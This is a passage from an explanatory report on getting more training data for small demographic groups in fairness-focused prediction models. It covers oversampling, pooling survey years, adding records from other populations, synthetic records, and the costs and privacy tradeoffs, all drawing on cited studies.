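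Oversampling a small group, as Pew did with Hispanic respondents, makes estimates for the whole population less precise, because the pollster has to weight the extra interviews down. If a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies 19% of the interviews, the population estimate is only as precise as one from a proportional sample 89% as large.

A survey designed only to estimate the population average would not oversample the small group. Rolf and colleagues trace the study of such allocations back to at least 1934, when Jerzy Neyman published his work on stratified sampling, which draws a set number of people from each group. His method makes a group's share of the sample proportional to its size times the spread of its answers, so a 5% group with a typical spread gets 5%. Errors in different groups' averages can cancel out in the total, but a prediction that is too high for one person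 does not offset one that is too low for another. A general-purpose survey may therefore have a good reason for its allocation and still be poorly suited to training prediction models.

Using a larger survey, as Ding and colleagues did for their replacement tasks, is the cheapest way to get more records. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) lists 246 training records for the smallest racial group in Adult and 4,879 for the smallest in ACSIncome, using 2018 data from 12 western states. Part of the increase comes from merging Native Hawaiians with American Indians, so the larger group is also more mixed.

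Pooling several years of data would help more. The Census Bureau publishes files that combine five years of American Community Survey records. With these, an average state would have about 1,700 American Indian and Alaska Native income records instead of about 345, which would cut the standard error of an estimate by more than half.

Pooled figures are less timely, and whether the gain in precision makes up for this depends on how fast the group is changing. Suppose the share of a group earning above $50,000 rises by d points every year. The five-year average describes the middle year, so it lags the latest year by 2d. If one year's estimate has a standard error of s, the expected squared error is s² for the latest year alone and

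s²/5 + 4d²

for the five years together. Pooling is better if d is less than about 0.45s. For 345 people, 30% of whom are high earners, s is 2.5 points, so pooling helps unless the share changes by more than 1.1 points a year. For a group of 20,000, it would stop helping at 0.14 points. The best choice can therefore be five years for a small group and one year for a large one, but a comparison between them would then mix a difference between groups with a difference between periods. A model fitted to all five years can reduce the problem by including the year as a feature, which allows for a change in the overall level of income but not for a change in what predicts it.

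### Records from a different population

Extra records may also come from another place. A simple case shows when they help. Suppose a researcher estimates the age coefficient for a target group and adds people from a second population whose true coefficient differs by d. If each population's own estimate has standard errors of s₁ and s₂, pooling all the records lowers the expected squared error only if

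d² < s₁² + s₂²

With 119 American Indian women, the age coefficient had a standard error of about $140 per year of age. Adding 1,000 similar records from elsewhere would help if the true coefficients differed by less than about $148. If the target group had 10,000 records, that limit would fall to about $50. When the difference exceeds the limit, the added records make the estimate worse, which is called negative transfer, even if they come from people of the same racial group.

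In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested this by predicting which intensive-care patients would die at 12 American hospitals. They trained on 1,500 patients from each hospital, then added records from other hospitals. Records from one hospital raised the ranking score by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. How easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart was a better guide to which hospitals' models would transfer well than similarity in patients' age, sex and race, which was unreliable. At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the score from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

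The effect on worst-group accuracy was inconsistent. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples, and the second hospital's patient mix supports that explanation. 96% of its patients were White, and a test set of 400 would include only about seven Black patients.

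In a follow-up, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether it helps to add records from the target group itself. They added patients of only one race from other hospitals to a base of 1,000, and adding more of them did not reliably bring larger gains. Raising a group's share of the data by adding a whole hospital did not reliably help either. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added 1,000 patients from the best, median and worst hospital.

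| Hospital added | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Some of the spread is probably chance, since a group of 40 test patients can easily gain or lose a few points. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy for the minority groups did track one quantity, the difference between the share of a group predicted to die and the share who died. If a model predicts death for 5% of a group and 10% die, it must be wrong about at least 5% of the group. Tan and colleagues suggest adding hospitals that shrink this difference, but choosing them requires a good estimate of the group's death rate, which a few dozen patients can't provide. They also recommend recalibrating the model's probabilities afterwards, but in their results this worsened the worst case for Black patients (−5.9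 points) and "Other" patients (−13.0).

Records from another group can sometimes be more useful than the group's own. Chari, Ba and colleagues (2022), in *MIME*, define the majority as the better-predicted group, which makes women the majority in Adult. They replaced some women with men while keeping the training total fixed. Accuracy for women was highest when men supplied about 60% of the records, and it rose in four of five trials, by about one point on average. Their explanation is that a harder-to-predict group has more people near the line between "above" and "below", and those people's records are the most useful for placing the line. The gain is probably overstated, because it compares the best of several mixtures with training on women alone.

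### Synthetic records

When researchers can't find more people, they can generate artificial records. SMOTE, a common method, places a new record at a random point between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours. Newer methods estimate the whole distribution of the records and sample from it. The artificial records still come from the same few people, so they can change how much influence a group has in training but can't add information missing from those people's data.

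Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) simulated two groups in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* and measured the gap between them in the share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies. The smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome had 1,000 records, and the test data had equal numbers of each combination.

| Training data | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
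| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Balanced by reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Balanced with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Amounts tuned, reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Amounts tuned, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Reweighting brought most of the improvement without adding artificial people. SMOTE added about two points more, which was less than the gain from tuning the amounts. Results with artificial records became unstable when Ma and colleagues cut one group to as few as 60 people, the size at which small groups in Adult would need the help. In their test on real data, they predicted reoffending among men and women, not income.

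The same limit is sharper with medical images. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), 40,000 artificial images, balanced by sex and age, improved predictions for the worst-predicted of ten groups when combined with 40,000 real images. With only 500 real images, the same artificial images made the model worse, because they differed from the real ones and outnumbered them.

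A generator of artificial records may represent some groups less accurately than others. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) generated 500,000 artificial records from ACS data on Black and White people in five large states and used them in place of the real records. White people outnumbered Black people about ten to one. With one of the best generators, the average mismatch between real and artificial records, measured over pairs of features, was 3.2 points for White men and 12.0 for Black men. Using a separate generator for each group cut these mismatches to 1.6 and 3.0.

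Better-matched artificial records did not always give better predictions. With another type of generator, an income model trained on artificial records ranked people less accurately than one trained on real records, by 5.4 points for White men and 6.1 for Black men. Using a separate generator for each group reduced the loss to 2.7 points for White men but increased it to 8.3 for Black men. The choice between pooling and separating groups therefore applies to generators as well as prediction models. The data included roughly 45,000 Black people, so separate generators would presumably do far worse with a group of 119.

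### Cost, burden, consent and privacy

Finding 1,860 American Indian women at random would require screening about 510,000 workers. Interviewers can save money by going to places where many Native people live, but the sample would then be less representative of Native people who live elsewhere. Chen and colleagues argue that in high-stakes uses, such as health care, the benefits of better data often outweigh the expense.

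That allocation would also spread the burden of answering unevenly. An American Indian woman would be about 16 times as likely to be interviewed as anyone else, and answering the ACS is compulsory. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can amount to surveillance or bypass consent, and they recommend treating the calculated share as one consideration among several. They add that when a group's share is far above its proportion of the population, researchers should ask why its members are so hard to predict. If the model was designed around the majority, better features may help more than additional people, and if the survey measures a group's income badly, extra interviews will repeat the error.

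Privacy is the usual reason for releasing artificial records instead of real ones. Generators with a formal privacy guarantee add random noise to the statistics they learn from. Noise that shifts a count by 10 people barely affects a count of 19,174, but it changes a count of 119 by 8%. In Andrey and colleagues' tests, a strong guarantee raised the mismatch under separate generators from 1.6 to 2.6 points for White men and from 3.0 to 8.1 points for Black men.

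Privacy protection can also hide a disparity from auditors. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) compared audits of a random forest on real and privacy-protected artificial versions of the Adult dataset. The shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes differed by 19 percentage points on the real data but by one on the artificial data. Auditors could avoid this by running the checks where the real records are kept and taking away only the results, although results for a group of a few dozen people can still reveal something about its members.
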